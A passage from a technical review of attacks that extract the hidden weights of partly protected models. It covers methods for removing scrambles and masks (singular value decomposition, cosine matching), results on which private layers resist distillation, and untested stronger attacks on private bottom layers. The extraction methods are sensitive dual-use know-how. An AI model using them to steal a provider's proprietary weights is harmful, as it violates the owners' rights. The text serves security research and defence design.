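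A published ancestor can undo reordering and rescaling, because neither changes the direction in which a column points. Suppose the published columns are (3, 4) and (5, 0), and fine-tuning turns them into (3.1, 3.9) and (4.9, 0.2). The TEE halves the first, doubles the second and swaps them, so the attacker sees (9.8, 0.4) and (1.55, 1.95). Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, gives the order away:

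| Exposed column | Similarity to (3, 4) | Similarity to (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (9.8, 0.4) | 0.632 | 0.999 |
| (1.55, 1.95) | 0.9996 | 0.622 |

The same comparison also gives the scale. The multiple of (3, 4) that best fits (1.55, 1.95) is 0.498, and dividing by it gives (3.11, 3.92), which is much closer to the provider's column than to the published one. The attacker recovers the fine-tuning while using the published weights only as a guide.

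Removing additive masks takes an extra step. ShadowNet adds random masks to its filters (in effect, the columns), but several filters share each mask. Zhang and colleagues subtracted every exposed filter from every other. When two filters shared a mask, it cancelled, so they could identify these pairs by their unusually small differences. They then assigned each recovered filter to the position of the nearest public filter, and more than 95% of these assignments were correct.

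Schemes that alter only a few weights are weak in a different way, because an attacker can find the altered weights and retrain only those. *MirageNet* reports that one such scheme, NNSplitter, changes just 0.002% of the weights. Trained weights sorted by size form a smooth curve, and the altered ones show up as clusters on it.

*MirageNet* proposes ConvShatter, a scramble for convolutional networks that subtracts a secret mixture of random filters from the real ones, adds decoys and shuffles the result. Copies of unprotected models were 2.60 times as accurate as copies of fully shielded ones. The ratio was 1.14 for GroupCover, a 2024 scheme, and 0.56 for ConvShatter. A ratio below 1 means that this particular attack did worse by using the scrambled weights than it would have without them. It overstates the protection, since an attacker can always ignore those weights and attack as if the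 model were fully shielded. A better attack may also exist, because the efficient version of ConvShatter subtracts the same mixture from every filter in a layer. Subtracting one exposed filter from another would cancel the mixture, as with ShadowNet, although the attacker would still have to work out the order of the input channels.

### ArrowCloak and its successors

In 2025, Wang and colleagues used column directions to break five schemes at once, and proposed ArrowCloak to hide the directions. It exposes each private column wᵢ as

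w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

in shuffled order, where v is a secret mask that all the columns share and the numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ from column to column. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke it without sending the model a single query:

1. Apply singular value decomposition to the exposed columns, after subtracting their average. The direction in which they vary most is close to v, because v runs through all of them.
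2. Remove everything along that direction from both the exposed and the published columns.
3. Match what is left by cosine similarity, using each column once.
4. For each matched pair, find the scale and the amount of mask that best explain the exposed column, then undo both.

The attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly in all six tests. On classification tasks with BERT-base, GPT-2 and an image transformer, the rebuilt models agreed with the victim models on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs, and their accuracy differed from that of the victim models by at most 1.59 percentage points.

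ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. Proving this requires showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers instead rewrote their own equation to resemble that problem, which proves nothing about how hard the weights are to recover.

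Using more mask directions weakens the attack. On BERT-base, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, agreement fell from 95.53% with 64 directions to 48.05% with 512. With two possible answers, 48% is no better than chance, so the stolen model was useless, even though, as Liu and colleagues stress, the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. But with 512 directions, the TEE would do less work by running a square layer itself than by removing the mask. BERT-base's hidden states have 768 numbers, so removing the mask takes 2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432 multiplications per token, while running the layer takes 768 × 768 = 589,824.

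Changing the scramble regularly can help the attacker, since each change gives another view of the same weights. Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, takes 32 columns from each of two views and counts how many independent directions they contain together. If each view's mask adds two directions, the count is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 when the same 32 columns are taken from both views, and 38 when only 30 are the same. The attacker can line up the two views by swapping columns and counting again. With four views, the attacker can remove the masks and then use the published model to recover the original order. The attacker then fine-tunes the result on labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the training data.

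Collapse produced close copies of protected models, including Qwen2.5 language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger scramble that mixes rows and columns, which on average cut the copies' accuracy to the fully shielded level. They tested it only against the unmodified Collapse attack and don't claim it would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

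### When the public part doesn't help

TEESlice relies on the principle that a truly public component reveals nothing private. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a design in which the user runs a frozen public image model and the server applies a private classifier, a single matrix, to encrypted features. The public part collects features from 52 points in the network and compresses each set to 2,000 numbers with a fixed random projection, giving 104,000 in all.

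The victim sorted photographs into 101 categories with 95.48% accuracy. The attacker sent it 6,400 unrelated images, received the probabilities of all the categories, and trained a surrogate (the attacker's copy) in one of three ways:

| What the attacker did with the public part | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| started from the same pretrained network and trained everything | 85.71% |
| kept the exact network frozen | 83.38% |
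| kept the exact network and projection frozen | 55.81% |

Reusing more of the exact public part made the surrogate worse. Wei and colleagues explain that freezing those parts leaves the attacker less of the surrogate to adjust. The number of queries also matters. With everything public frozen, the attacker had only the private matrix left to learn, which has 104,000 weights for each category. The attacker had 6,400 answers, about 6% of the number needed to determine those weights, so many wrong matrices fitted the answers equally well.

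The same count suggests that the order would reverse with enough queries. After about 104,000 sufficiently varied images, an attacker with the exact public part could solve for the private matrix, if the encrypted calculation were precise enough. Training everything probably wouldn't match that. The experiment also doesn't show that a public ancestor is useless, since all three attacks began with the same pretrained network. Against an ordinary fine-tuned classifier that exposed nothing, training everything from that starting point reached 93.11% accuracy, compared with the victim's 94.54%. Once the attacker has thousands of queries and sees probabilities, full shielding is much less safe than the 2023 tests suggest.

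A public part can still help a thief if it leaves the private part too simple a task. In another test, Wei and colleagues took features only from the end of the public network, which has discarded most of the detail that doesn't help tell objects apart. This simplified the private part's task, and surrogates were 19 to 27 points more accurate with the same number of queries. Exposing some of the provider's own trained weights raised their accuracy even more, by 43 to 44 points at 5,000 queries. All these tests used image classifiers, and Wei and colleagues leave language models to future work.

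### What shared layers reveal in partial merging

Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one published model by averaging or adding their weight changes. In partial merging, each participant contributes its lower layers and keeps its upper layers private. In *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging* (ICML 2026), Wu, Hao and Lim asked whether one participant could copy another's private layers with about 100 queries.

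They used CLIP image models and merged 75% of the layers by default. The table shows how accurate the copies were when the attacker had none of the victim's data. It covers two victim tasks, recognising textures and classifying satellite images, each with a smaller model (ViT-B/32) and a larger one (ViT-L/14).

| What the attacker knew | Textures, smaller | Satellite, smaller | Textures, larger | Satellite, larger |
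|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the merged layers | 2.4% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| the victim's own lower layers | 37.3% | 53.7% | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| the design of the private layers | 2.7% | 48.5% | 65.4% | 93.8% |
| both | 85.2% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 52.5% |

An attacker who knew the design also started the private layers from the published weights. Those weights probably account for much of the improvement, though the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of knowing the design. With the victim's lower layers and a published starting point, 100 queries were enough for a close copy in three of the four cases. The larger model's satellite result is a strange exception, because the attacker did much better there without the victim's lower layers.

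Wu and colleagues advise participants to focus more on protecting their lower layers and training data than on hiding the design. The results for the smaller model support that advice, but for the larger model the design and the published weights mattered far more than the lower layers. Wu and colleagues also recommend having a trusted party merge the layers, so that participants see only the merged layers and not one another's originals.

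### Models without a public ancestor

All of these shortcuts require a close ancestor of the model. An unrelated model of the same size and design won't work because its hidden states use different coordinates, so its layers wouldn't fit the gap and its columns wouldn't line up with the scrambled ones. A company that publishes an early version of its model and keeps later ones private gives the attacker such an ancestor. If a company trains a model from scratch and publishes no version of it, the attacker has to go back to random weights or to averaging the neighbouring layers.

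Between these extremes, the value of an ancestor depends on how much the weights have changed in further training. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the exact published checkpoint and that fine-tuning changed it only slightly. Long training on large amounts of new data would increase E, and at some point the published layers would be little better than random ones. Nobody seems to have measured that point for a large language model.

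## How the location of the private layers changes the attack

A provider can make an attack harder by keeping more layers private, but each one adds to the provider's computing bill and leaves customers less of the model to adapt. Huang and colleagues claim that choosing the right layers avoids most of this trade-off. In their experiments, keeping one or two layers private at the bottom of a large language model protected it about as well as keeping every layer private, while the same number at the top gave little protection. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it's less clear what causes it or whether it would persist under a better attack.

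### Bottom layers against top layers

The most direct comparison uses Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers. Huang and colleagues withheld either the first two layers or the last two and attacked with FT-all, which trains the substitute and the public layers together. The replica had a distillation ratio of 74.9% when the last two layers were private and 21.7% when the first two were. The lower ratio is no better than the 22.6% for a model trained from scratch on the same examples. With the first two layers private, the replica answered 50.5% of PIQA's two-choice questions correctly and solved 0.01% of the GSM8K mathematics problems.

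SOLID, their design for split deployment, relies on this difference. In *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (2024), an early version of the paper, they called it SCARA and tested it on five models with FT-all:

| Model | Private bottom layers | Share of the model | Ratio | Ratio with every layer private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 | 2.5% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | 3.2% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
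| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 3.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 2 of 32 | 6.3% | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2 of 24 | 8.3% | 26.2% | 25.4% |

The early version once gives the private share of Llama2-70B as 1.25%. This is a mistake, because 1.25% is one layer out of 80 and the design keeps two private. Later figures for the same experiments differ by up to 0.3 points.

The replicas of the three larger models learned nothing useful. A ratio slightly below the floor comes from tests on which both models were guessing, so it doesn't mean extra protection. Phi-2's replica learned a little, scoring 34.6% on the easier ARC science test, compared with 27.0% for the model trained from scratch. Withholding only the last layer, by comparison, left ratios of 74% to 89% on four of these models.

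The other two attacks did no better. FT-closed, which trains only the substitute, and SEM, which matches the private layers' output directly, never had a ratio above 27% on any of the five models. The SEM result on Mistral-7B looks unreliable, though, because ten of its nonzero detailed scores are identical, to two decimal places, to those for the model with every layer private. Two separately trained models would hardly ever agree that closely, so someone may have copied the wrong column.

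More data didn't help either. When Huang and colleagues increased the attack set for Llama2-7B from 51,000 examples to 500,000, the ratio only went from 25.3% to 25.8%, still at the floor. When only the last layer was private, the same increase brought the attacker's copy close to the original model's scores.

Location matters less when the provider withholds a lot. A comparison design based on SAP, an earlier system, made the first six layers public, kept everything above them private, and added random noise to the logits on the server. This design withheld 92.5% of Llama2-70B and gave a ratio of 21.8%, the same within the margin of error as withholding two bottom layers.

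At the other extreme, keeping only part of a bottom layer private may not be enough to protect the model. In Llama2-7B, the average ratio fell to the floor only when the whole first layer, about 200 million weights, was private. In Mistral-7B, about 100 million private weights were enough, which is less than one layer, but with fewer the ratio rose to about 40 points above the floor. Mathematics was easier to protect than common-sense reasoning, requiring 1% of Llama2-7B's weights to be withheld rather than 3%.

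### Moving the private layer up the stack

To find where the protection stops, Huang and colleagues withheld one layer at a time from two 32-layer models, testing every second layer from layer 0 (the first) to layer 30. They averaged the scores before dividing, which makes the floors higher than those reported above.

| Private layer | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| 8 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
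| 14 | 31.9% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 36.9% | 28.8% |
| 20 | 51.0% | 29.8% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 42.1% |
| 28 | 80.3% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 86.2% | 64.1% |
| every layer | 31.4% | 26.1% |

In Llama2-7B, the protection held for private layers up to layer 14, then weakened steadily for later ones. In Mistral-7B, it hardly weakened before layer 20, then weakened sharply at layer 24. In Phi-2, where the private layers were tested in pairs, only the first pair protected the model as well as full secrecy did, even though Phi-2 has 32 layers, like Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Phi-1.5 behaved like Phi-2. In the much smaller OPT-350M, withholding the middle layers gave the most protection.

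The averages again hide large differences between skills. With layer 16 of Llama2-7B private, the replica scored 43.2% on MMLU's exam questions, close to the original's 45.8%, but solved none of the GSM8K problems. Mathematics scores stayed below 1% until the private layer was layer 26. A provider who mainly wants to protect factual knowledge would therefore need to keep a lower layer private than one who wants to protect mathematical skill.

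In these results, making any single layer in the lower half private protected the two 7-billion-parameter models about as well as making the first layer private, so a provider could choose among those layers for other reasons.

Customers can fine-tune Llama2-70B about equally well whether its bottom two or top two layers are private, so their needs don't decide which to hide. After fine-tuning for mathematics, the model scored 62.4% with the bottom two private and 62.5% with the top two, and scores on the other five tasks were similarly close. The number of private layers affects fine-tuning more. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B with one private bottom layer raised its GSM8K score by 43%, from 20.2% to 29.0%, but the gain fell to 7% when Huang and colleagues withheld several more layers, and eventually to about zero. SOLID therefore looks for the smallest private part that is still safe.

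### How SOLID chooses its layers

Attacking every possible arrangement would take a lot of computing, so SOLID uses a quick estimate called distillation difficulty. For a set of private layers I, it is

DD(I) = E[ℓ(f(X; θ₀(I)), Y)],

where θ₀(I) is the model with the layers in I replaced by random weights, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and X and Y are a prompt and its correct answer. In other words, it is the replica's loss before the attacker has trained anything. A higher score should mean a harder attack. The procedure has four steps:

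1. Collect about 1,500 questions and instructions with answers.
2. Replace every layer with random weights, measure the loss, and average it over three random starts.
3. Measure the loss again with only the first layer random, then the first two, and so on.
4. Stop at the first set that scores at least 95% of the value for the fully random model.

On Llama2-7B, the fully random model scores 11.19, so the threshold is 10.63. Replacing just the first layer gives 11.11, and SOLID stops there.

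Huang and colleagues justify the score by arguing that fine-tuning hardly changes the weights of a large network, so the loss after the attack should be close to the loss before it. This argument is weak because small changes in many weights can change the loss a great deal, which is why fine-tuning works. The results of actual attacks are better evidence. Across the sets of private layers tested, the correlation between the score and the distillation ratio was between −0.92 and −0.98 on four models.

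Most of that correlation comes from the difference between low and high layers, and the score is less reliable near the boundary. In Mistral-7B, layer 14 scored 10.71 and the attack failed, while layer 26 scored 10.34 and the attack had a ratio of 49.6%. With a threshold of 90% instead of 95%, SOLID would have passed layer 26 as safe if it had considered that layer.

A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. Llama2-7B with one random layer at position 0 or 14 has a higher loss than this. The random layer therefore disrupts the 31 correct layers as well as omitting the original layer's contribution, so the score may measure this disruption more than the difficulty of replacing the layer.

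### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They prove a theorem about a simplified transformer in which each layer computes

φ(X) = X + softmax(XQ(XK)ᵀ / (√r ‖X‖²)) X.

As before, X has one row per token, Q and K are the query and key matrices, and r is the width of the head. These layers have no feed-forward network and no value matrix. The theorem makes several further assumptions:

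- The model is infinitely deep, and the norms of Q and K never exceed a constant D.
- One layer is private, a fraction α of the way up the stack, and the replica's other layers are exactly right.
- The attacker's versions of the private Q and K come from a continuous probability distribution, so no particular pair of matrices has a positive chance of coming up.
- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all possible texts do, and none is all zeros.

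Under these assumptions there is a threshold α* between 0 and 1. If α < α*, then with probability one the replica's output, scaled to unit size, has the same vector in every row. The output then doesn't distinguish one token from another, so the attack has failed. If α > α*, there is at least one victim model for which, whatever weights the attacker recovers, the rows differ on some input. The layer at the threshold is the transition layer.

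The proof compares two rates of growth. It treats each layer as doubling the part of the hidden states that all tokens share, while the differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β depends on D. An error in the private layer changes the shared part, and each layer above it doubles that change. With L layers, the doubling happens about (1 − α)L times, while the differences have grown by at most (1 + β)ᴸ. The shared part wins if 2^(1−α) is greater than 1 + β, which gives

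α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β)).

For example, if β is 0.5, α* is about 0.42, so an error anywhere in the bottom 42% of the stack eventually swamps the differences between tokens.

### What is wrong with the explanation

The main problem is that the original model collapses too. Suppose two tokens have hidden states of 1 and 3, and attention weights them equally, so each layer adds their average to both. The first layer returns 3 and 5, the second 7 and 9, the third 15 and 17, and the tenth 2,047 and 2,049. After scaling, the two tokens are almost identical, even though this example has no private layers or incorrect weights.

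The same thing happens with any weights the theorem allows. Because Q and K are bounded, every token gets at least a fixed minimum share of attention, so each layer pulls the rows closer together relative to their size. The only exceptions are inputs whose shared part cancels exactly. If the two numbers are −1 and 1, their average is zero and they stay the same at every layer. If the first is −0.99 instead, the average is 0.005 and doubles at every layer until it is much larger than the difference between them. The theorem describes how an error disturbs an exactly balanced input, and there's no reason to think that trained models depend on such a balance.

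A second difficulty is that the theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the error. A continuous distribution can be concentrated tightly around the true weights, so under the theorem even a replica whose private weights are correct to nine decimal places fails. Real models tolerate much larger errors. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-70B, they rounded its weights to four bits, which leaves 16 levels for each weight. The rounded model still improved from 53.2% to 64.1% on mathematics.

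They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the theorem directly. The only private weights in the theorem are one layer's query and key matrices, and in one setting for Llama2-7B they withheld exactly those matrices in the first layer. The replica still had a ratio of about 85%, although the theorem, taken literally, implies that it should fail completely.

The second half of the theorem is also limited, because it shows only that some specially built model avoids the collapse when the private layer is high in the stack. It doesn't show that an attacker can recover a typical model's upper layers, since the vectors for different tokens can differ and still be wrong. The case for withholding bottom layers therefore depends on the experiments.

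### Errors from below

Less formally, low layers might be harder to replace because an error in a low layer passes through more of the model before it reaches the output. If each later layer increased the relative error by a tenth, an error of 1% in the first of 32 layers would grow to about 19% by the end, while the same error in the second-to-last layer would grow to 1.1%.

Huang and colleagues looked for this effect by slightly changing the weights in Llama2-7B's first layer and comparing the hidden states with the originals at every layer. The difference grew steadily with depth. But they measured its absolute size, and hidden states themselves tend to grow as layers add to them, as they do in the theorem's simplified layers. The measurements therefore don't show whether the error grows faster than the hidden states, which is what matters.

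The public layers are also more useful to the attacker when they come first. If the last layer is missing, the 31 layers below it supply the right hidden states, and the substitute only has to learn to process them. If the first layer is missing, all the public layers receive meaningless inputs at the start of training, and the training signal for the substitute must pass back through all of them. FT-all may also damage their weights in the meantime, as joint retraining may have done in one of the 2018 game-playing agents.

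This second explanation would make low layers hard to *train* but not hard to *determine*. SEM is the best available test of it, because SEM compares the substitute with the original where the private layers end, so the training signal never passes through the public layers. SEM also failed. For the models with one private layer, the attacker knew the correct output for every prompt, went through the examples 30 times, and made roughly 48,000 updates.

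That failure is as surprising as SEM's result on the last layer, because the attacker again had far more equations than unknowns. Either the remaining error was small but still enough to disrupt the public layers, or the training went badly. The benchmark scores look the same in both cases, but someone could tell them apart by measuring the substitute's remaining error, adding random errors of the same size to the original's hidden states, and checking whether the original also fails.

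### What the attacker can send and receive

The location of the private layers also affects which inputs the attacker can send them. The methods that recovered whole transformer blocks in 2026 work only if the attacker can send any vector, which is usually possible when the private layers are in the middle of the model.

A private bottom part accepts only token numbers, which blocks those methods as they stand. The attacker can't scale an input, reverse it or nudge it slightly to measure a slope. But the attacker isn't short of information. Llama2-7B's 32,000 tokens, sent one at a time, return

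32,000 × 4,096 = 131 million numbers,

nearly as many as the 135 million weights in a layer's feed-forward network. Single-token prompts also take attention out of the problem, as in the attack on whole blocks. There are also about a billion two-token prompts, which would help the attacker to work out the attention weights. The restriction rules out some methods of solving for the layer without making the layer unidentifiable.

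If the embedding matrix is public, the attacker can look up the exact vector that enters the first private layer, which helps the attack. Huang and colleagues seem to have left the matrix public in SOLID, because they list it separately and withheld it only in the largest private sets for the two Phi models. Withholding it would add about 131 million unknowns for Llama2-7B. If the private layers run in a TEE on the user's machine, the provider should also make sure that the interface accepts only token IDs, not embedded vectors. Accepting vectors would let the attacker feed arbitrary inputs to the private layers, which placing those layers at the bottom of the model otherwise prevents.

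If the private layers are at the top and return full logits, an attacker can use the logits to recover the final matrix and start attacking the layers below it. If they return only the chosen token, they reveal much less per query than private bottom layers, which must return complete hidden states so that the user's machine can continue the computation. By this measure, the bottom is a worse place to hide layers, yet it had the advantage in the experiments.

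Fine-tuning, however, favours putting the private layers at the bottom. A customer who trains the layers above a frozen private part never needs gradients from it. If the private part is in the middle or at the top and the customer trains layers below it, the server has to send gradients back, and these can reveal a lot about the private weights.

However, putting the private bottom layers on a remote server reduces the user's privacy, because the user has to send the text itself. A hospital that can't upload patient data would need the private layers in protected hardware on its own premises, where the attacker can make unlimited queries.

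### Stronger attacks on bottom layers

Huang and colleagues started every substitute from random weights. Their largest data set contained at most 256 million tokens, about 0.01% of what Meta used to train Llama 2. The tenfold increase in data suggests a bit more of the same training wouldn't help, but a better method or much longer training might.

When the private layers are at the bottom, the attacker's machine runs every layer above them, so it can compute the original model's hidden states at those layers and its full logits for any text. The attacker could improve the substitute by training it to match all of these. Each token would provide 32,000 target logits instead of one recorded answer, and training would weight errors by how much they change the output. None of the three attacks used this method. An attacker could also combine the existing attacks by training the substitute with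 SEM first and then fine-tuning the complete replica.

Because a random layer disrupts the model so badly, starting with a layer that does nothing might matter even more. The attacker could make a layer pass its input on unchanged by setting to zero the two matrices that write its results into the hidden state. If the original layer changes the hidden states only slightly, this replica would work reasonably well before any training. The approach seems more promising for a middle layer than for the first one, which has to turn separate word vectors into something the rest of the model can use. Blagoev and colleagues' work on lost layers also suggests avoiding a random start, since random weights were the worst of the three replacements they tried. The apparent safety of layer 14 in Llama2-7B may therefore depend on the attacker starting from random weights.

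If a model was fine-tuned from a published one, an attacker's obvious first guess for the private bottom layers is the published model's bottom layers. SOLID calculates its difficulty score with random weights in place of the private layers, so the score doesn't account for this guess. The provider could calculate the same score with the published layers instead, and a low result would mean that withholding the private layers protects very little.

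Research on ordinary distillation gives more reason for caution. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) describe attackers by how many queries they can make, how much data they have and how they can use the interface. They found that these assumptions determine whether antidistillation sampling, which alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training, counts as effective. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a defence can look effective straight after distillation but fail once the attacker continues with reinforcement learning. Neither paper is about private layers, and reinforcement learning would be a poor first step for the replicas here, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from.

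Nobody seems to have published a test of these stronger attacks on the private bottom layers of a language model. In 2026, research on better attacks against partly protected models has turned to other targets. Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, for example, attack private weights that the provider exposes in scrambled form. Their methods need those scrambled weights, so they can't recover a bottom layer whose weights never leave the server or the TEE.

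## Whether small models are easier to steal from than large ones

Published experiments don't show whether small models are easier to steal from than large ones. Researchers have tested most of these attacks on small models, and several experiments also withheld very little of the model, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Folkerts and Tsoutsos argue that language models are harder to extract than image classifiers because they have billions of parameters and many layers, but they also predict that wider models will leak more information per query. If larger models are harder to steal from, the providers most at risk are those whose models are small enough to run on phones and laptops.

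### Small models and small private parts

The table, ordered by model size, lists attacks on private weights that the attacker never received in any form. Percentages show how much of the gap in average score the replica closed between the floor (a model trained with every layer private) and the original.

| Model | Private part | What the attacker gets back | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
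| Synthetic block, 1 million weights | all of it | last token's hidden state, for any input vectors | output error of 0.8% or less | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million | one attention head | the head's output, for any input vectors | mean squared error of 0.002 | Folkerts and Tsoutsos |
| OPT-350M | 2 of 24 layers | text | bottom 71%, middle 60%, top 63% | Huang and colleagues |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 2 of 24 layers | text | bottom 2%, middle 65%, top 84% | Huang and colleagues |
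| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 2 of 32 layers | text | bottom 5%, middle 63%, top 84% | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 layers | text | bottom 0%, middle 8%, top 80% | Huang and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 layers | text | bottom 0%, middle 4%, top 51% | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 layers | text | bottom 0%, top 72% | Huang and colleagues |

The attack on GPT-2 Small succeeded against a small private part, and the size of the whole model had little to do with it. The attacker queried the head directly and had to find only 147,456 weights, about 0.1% of the model. One head of Llama2-70B has about 3 million weights (3 × 8,192 × 128), less than half as many as a single layer of GPT-2 Small. An attacker with the same access to that head would face a larger problem, but a far smaller one than recovering all of Llama2-70B.

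*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) includes scripts for attacking the feed-forward network in the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-0.6B is a real trained model, whereas most exact attacks target synthetic blocks. But the attacked network has only about 9.4 million weights, under 2% of the model. The method also assumes that the attacker can query this network separately from the rest of the layer.

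A model's size alone does not determine how easily its private layers can be stolen. The final matrices of OpenAI's commercial models were vulnerable to attack in 2024, and a fairly short training run recovered most of the value of Llama2-70B's last two layers. Yet keeping two bottom layers private protected a model of only 1.3 billion parameters from the same attack.

### Equal numbers of private weights

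Huang and colleagues also withheld parts of the bottom layers, so we can compare four models with roughly the same number of private weights. The figures again show how much of the gap between the floor and the original model the replica closed.

| Model | 20 million private | 50 million private | 100 million private | Whole first layer private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 41% | 11% | 2% | 11% |
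| Phi-2 | 51% | 41% | 6% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 49% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama2-7B | 77% | 50% | 33% | 0% |

With 20 million private weights, the attacks worked better on the larger models. One reason is that larger models have larger layers. In Llama2-7B, 20 million weights cover only the first layer's key matrix, while in Phi-1.5 they cover all the attention weights in that layer. When the whole first layer was private, the larger models were slightly safer.

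Whether the provider withheld a complete layer therefore seems to matter more than the number of private weights or the size of the model. In the 2018 experiments on image classifiers and game-playing agents, the number of missing weights was also a poor predictor of difficulty.

### What changes between 350 million and 70 billion parameters

In the first table, the success of attacks on the top layers shows no clear trend with model size. The bottom layers were easy to replace in OPT-350M but hard to replace in Phi-1.5 and every larger model. The middle layers were easy to replace in models up to and including Phi-2, but hard to replace in the two 7-billion-parameter models.

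Depth doesn't explain either change. OPT-350M and Phi-1.5 both have 24 layers, yet when the bottom two layers were private, the attacker got 71% of the way with one and 2% with the other. Phi-2 has 32 layers, like Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, but its middle layers were much easier to replace, even though the provider withheld two of them instead of one.

The attacks on small models also had more data for each missing weight. Huang and colleagues used the same 51,000 examples throughout:

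| Private part | Private weights | Examples per million private weights |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, two layers | 25 million | 2,000 |
| Phi-1.5, two layers | 101 million | 510 |
| Phi-2, two layers | 157 million | 320 |
| Llama2-7B, one layer | 202 million | 250 |
| Llama2-70B, two layers | 1.7 billion | 30 |

One result counts against the explanation that large models are safer because attackers have fewer examples per private weight. The attack on Llama2-7B's bottom layer used 500,000 examples, or about 2,500 per million private weights. That ratio was higher than in the attack on OPT-350M, yet the Llama2-7B attack failed completely.

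The remaining differences are hard to separate, because the six models come from four families with different designs and training data.

### The OPT-350M test

Huang and colleagues chose OPT-350M to check whether their findings held for a small model. They made two layers private at a time and attacked each of the twelve pairs. They label the columns in their detailed results as if the model had 36 layers in groups of three, so the layer numbers below assume the columns are consecutive pairs. The difficulty score, which SOLID uses to choose private layers, is the replica's loss before any training.

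| Private layers | Difficulty score | Distillation ratio | Progress from floor to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 5.92 | 88.8% | 71% |
| 2–3 | 9.32 | 91.5% | 78% |
| 4–5 | 9.04 | 85.7% | 63% |
| 6–7 | 8.60 | 81.4% | 52% |
| 8–9 | 8.83 | 81.1% | 52% |
| 10–11 | 8.73 | 82.7% | 56% |
| 12–13 | 7.17 | 84.6% | 60% |
| 14–15 | 5.82 | 88.1% | 69% |
| 16–17 | 5.18 | 88.1% | 69% |
| 18–19 | 4.65 | 90.2% | 75% |
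| 20–21 | 4.92 | 89.1% | 72% |
| 22–23 | 4.15 | 85.4% | 63% |
| all | 10.89 | 61.1% | 0% |

The safest layers to withhold from OPT-350M were just below the middle of the stack, but even then the replica closed more than half the gap between the floor and the original. No pair of layers protected OPT-350M the way the bottom pair protected Phi-1.5.

The difficulty score was a poor guide to which pairs of layers were safer. Huang and colleagues report a correlation with the distillation ratio of −0.33, or −0.24 when they compared only the rankings. Both are far weaker than the correlations on the larger models. The largest mismatch was for layers 2 and 3, which had the highest score of any pair but were the easiest to replace. Using the averages in the table, leaving out that pair strengthens the correlation from −0.45 to −0.78.

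The low scores did give a useful warning. SOLID's threshold here is 10.35, which is 95% of the score for the fully random model. None of the twelve pairs comes close, so SOLID would have rejected them all, and the attack results suggest that this would have been correct.

OPT-350M is also a weak model. It solved 1.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems and none of the programming tasks, and its 26% on MMLU was barely better than guessing. LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, is a more informative test because the original scored 40.5% and the model with every layer private scored zero. The top pair of layers was the safest on LAMBADA, with a replica score of 18.1%, compared with 21.7% for layers 6 and 7 and 33.0% for layers 2 and 3. The advantage of the middle layers therefore depends partly on which tests are included in the average.

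The design of OPT-350M may matter as much as its size. It normalises hidden states after each attention and feed-forward step, while the other five models normalise the input to each step. Normalisation affects how errors spread through the layers, so the unusual results could come from this difference.

### How much the attacker needs to see

If the server returns hidden states, a larger model has more unknown weights to solve for but also gives the attacker more numbers per token. A standard layer of width D has about 12D² weights and returns D numbers for each token, so about 12D tokens provide as many equations as unknowns.

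In GPT-2 Small, the attention matrices hold 4 × 768² weights and the feed-forward network holds 8 × 768², ignoring small terms such as biases. That makes 7.1 million in all, and

7,077,888 / 768 = 9,216 tokens.

A layer of Llama2-70B has about 856 million weights and returns 8,192 numbers per token, which gives about 104,000 tokens. The same count for two other models is:

| Model | Width | Weights in one layer | Tokens to match the unknowns |
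|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 7.1 million | 9,200 |
| Llama2-7B | 4,096 | 202 million | 49,000 |
| Llama2-70B | 8,192 | 856 million | 104,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.2 billion | 195,000 |

Llama 3.1 405B is more than 3,000 times the size of GPT-2 Small, but the minimum number of tokens an attacker needs per layer is only 21 times as high. For Llama2-70B, about a hundred conversations of 1,000 tokens would meet that minimum, and the returned hidden states would fill 1.7 GB. Real attacks need more tokens because the hidden states that text produces resemble one another. Even a hundred times as many would be about 10 million tokens, which a paying customer could collect.

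The count changes if the server returns only text. A token from Llama 2's vocabulary carries at most 15 bits, however wide the model is. Determining 856 million weights to 16 bits each would take at least

856 million × 16 / 15 = 913 million tokens,

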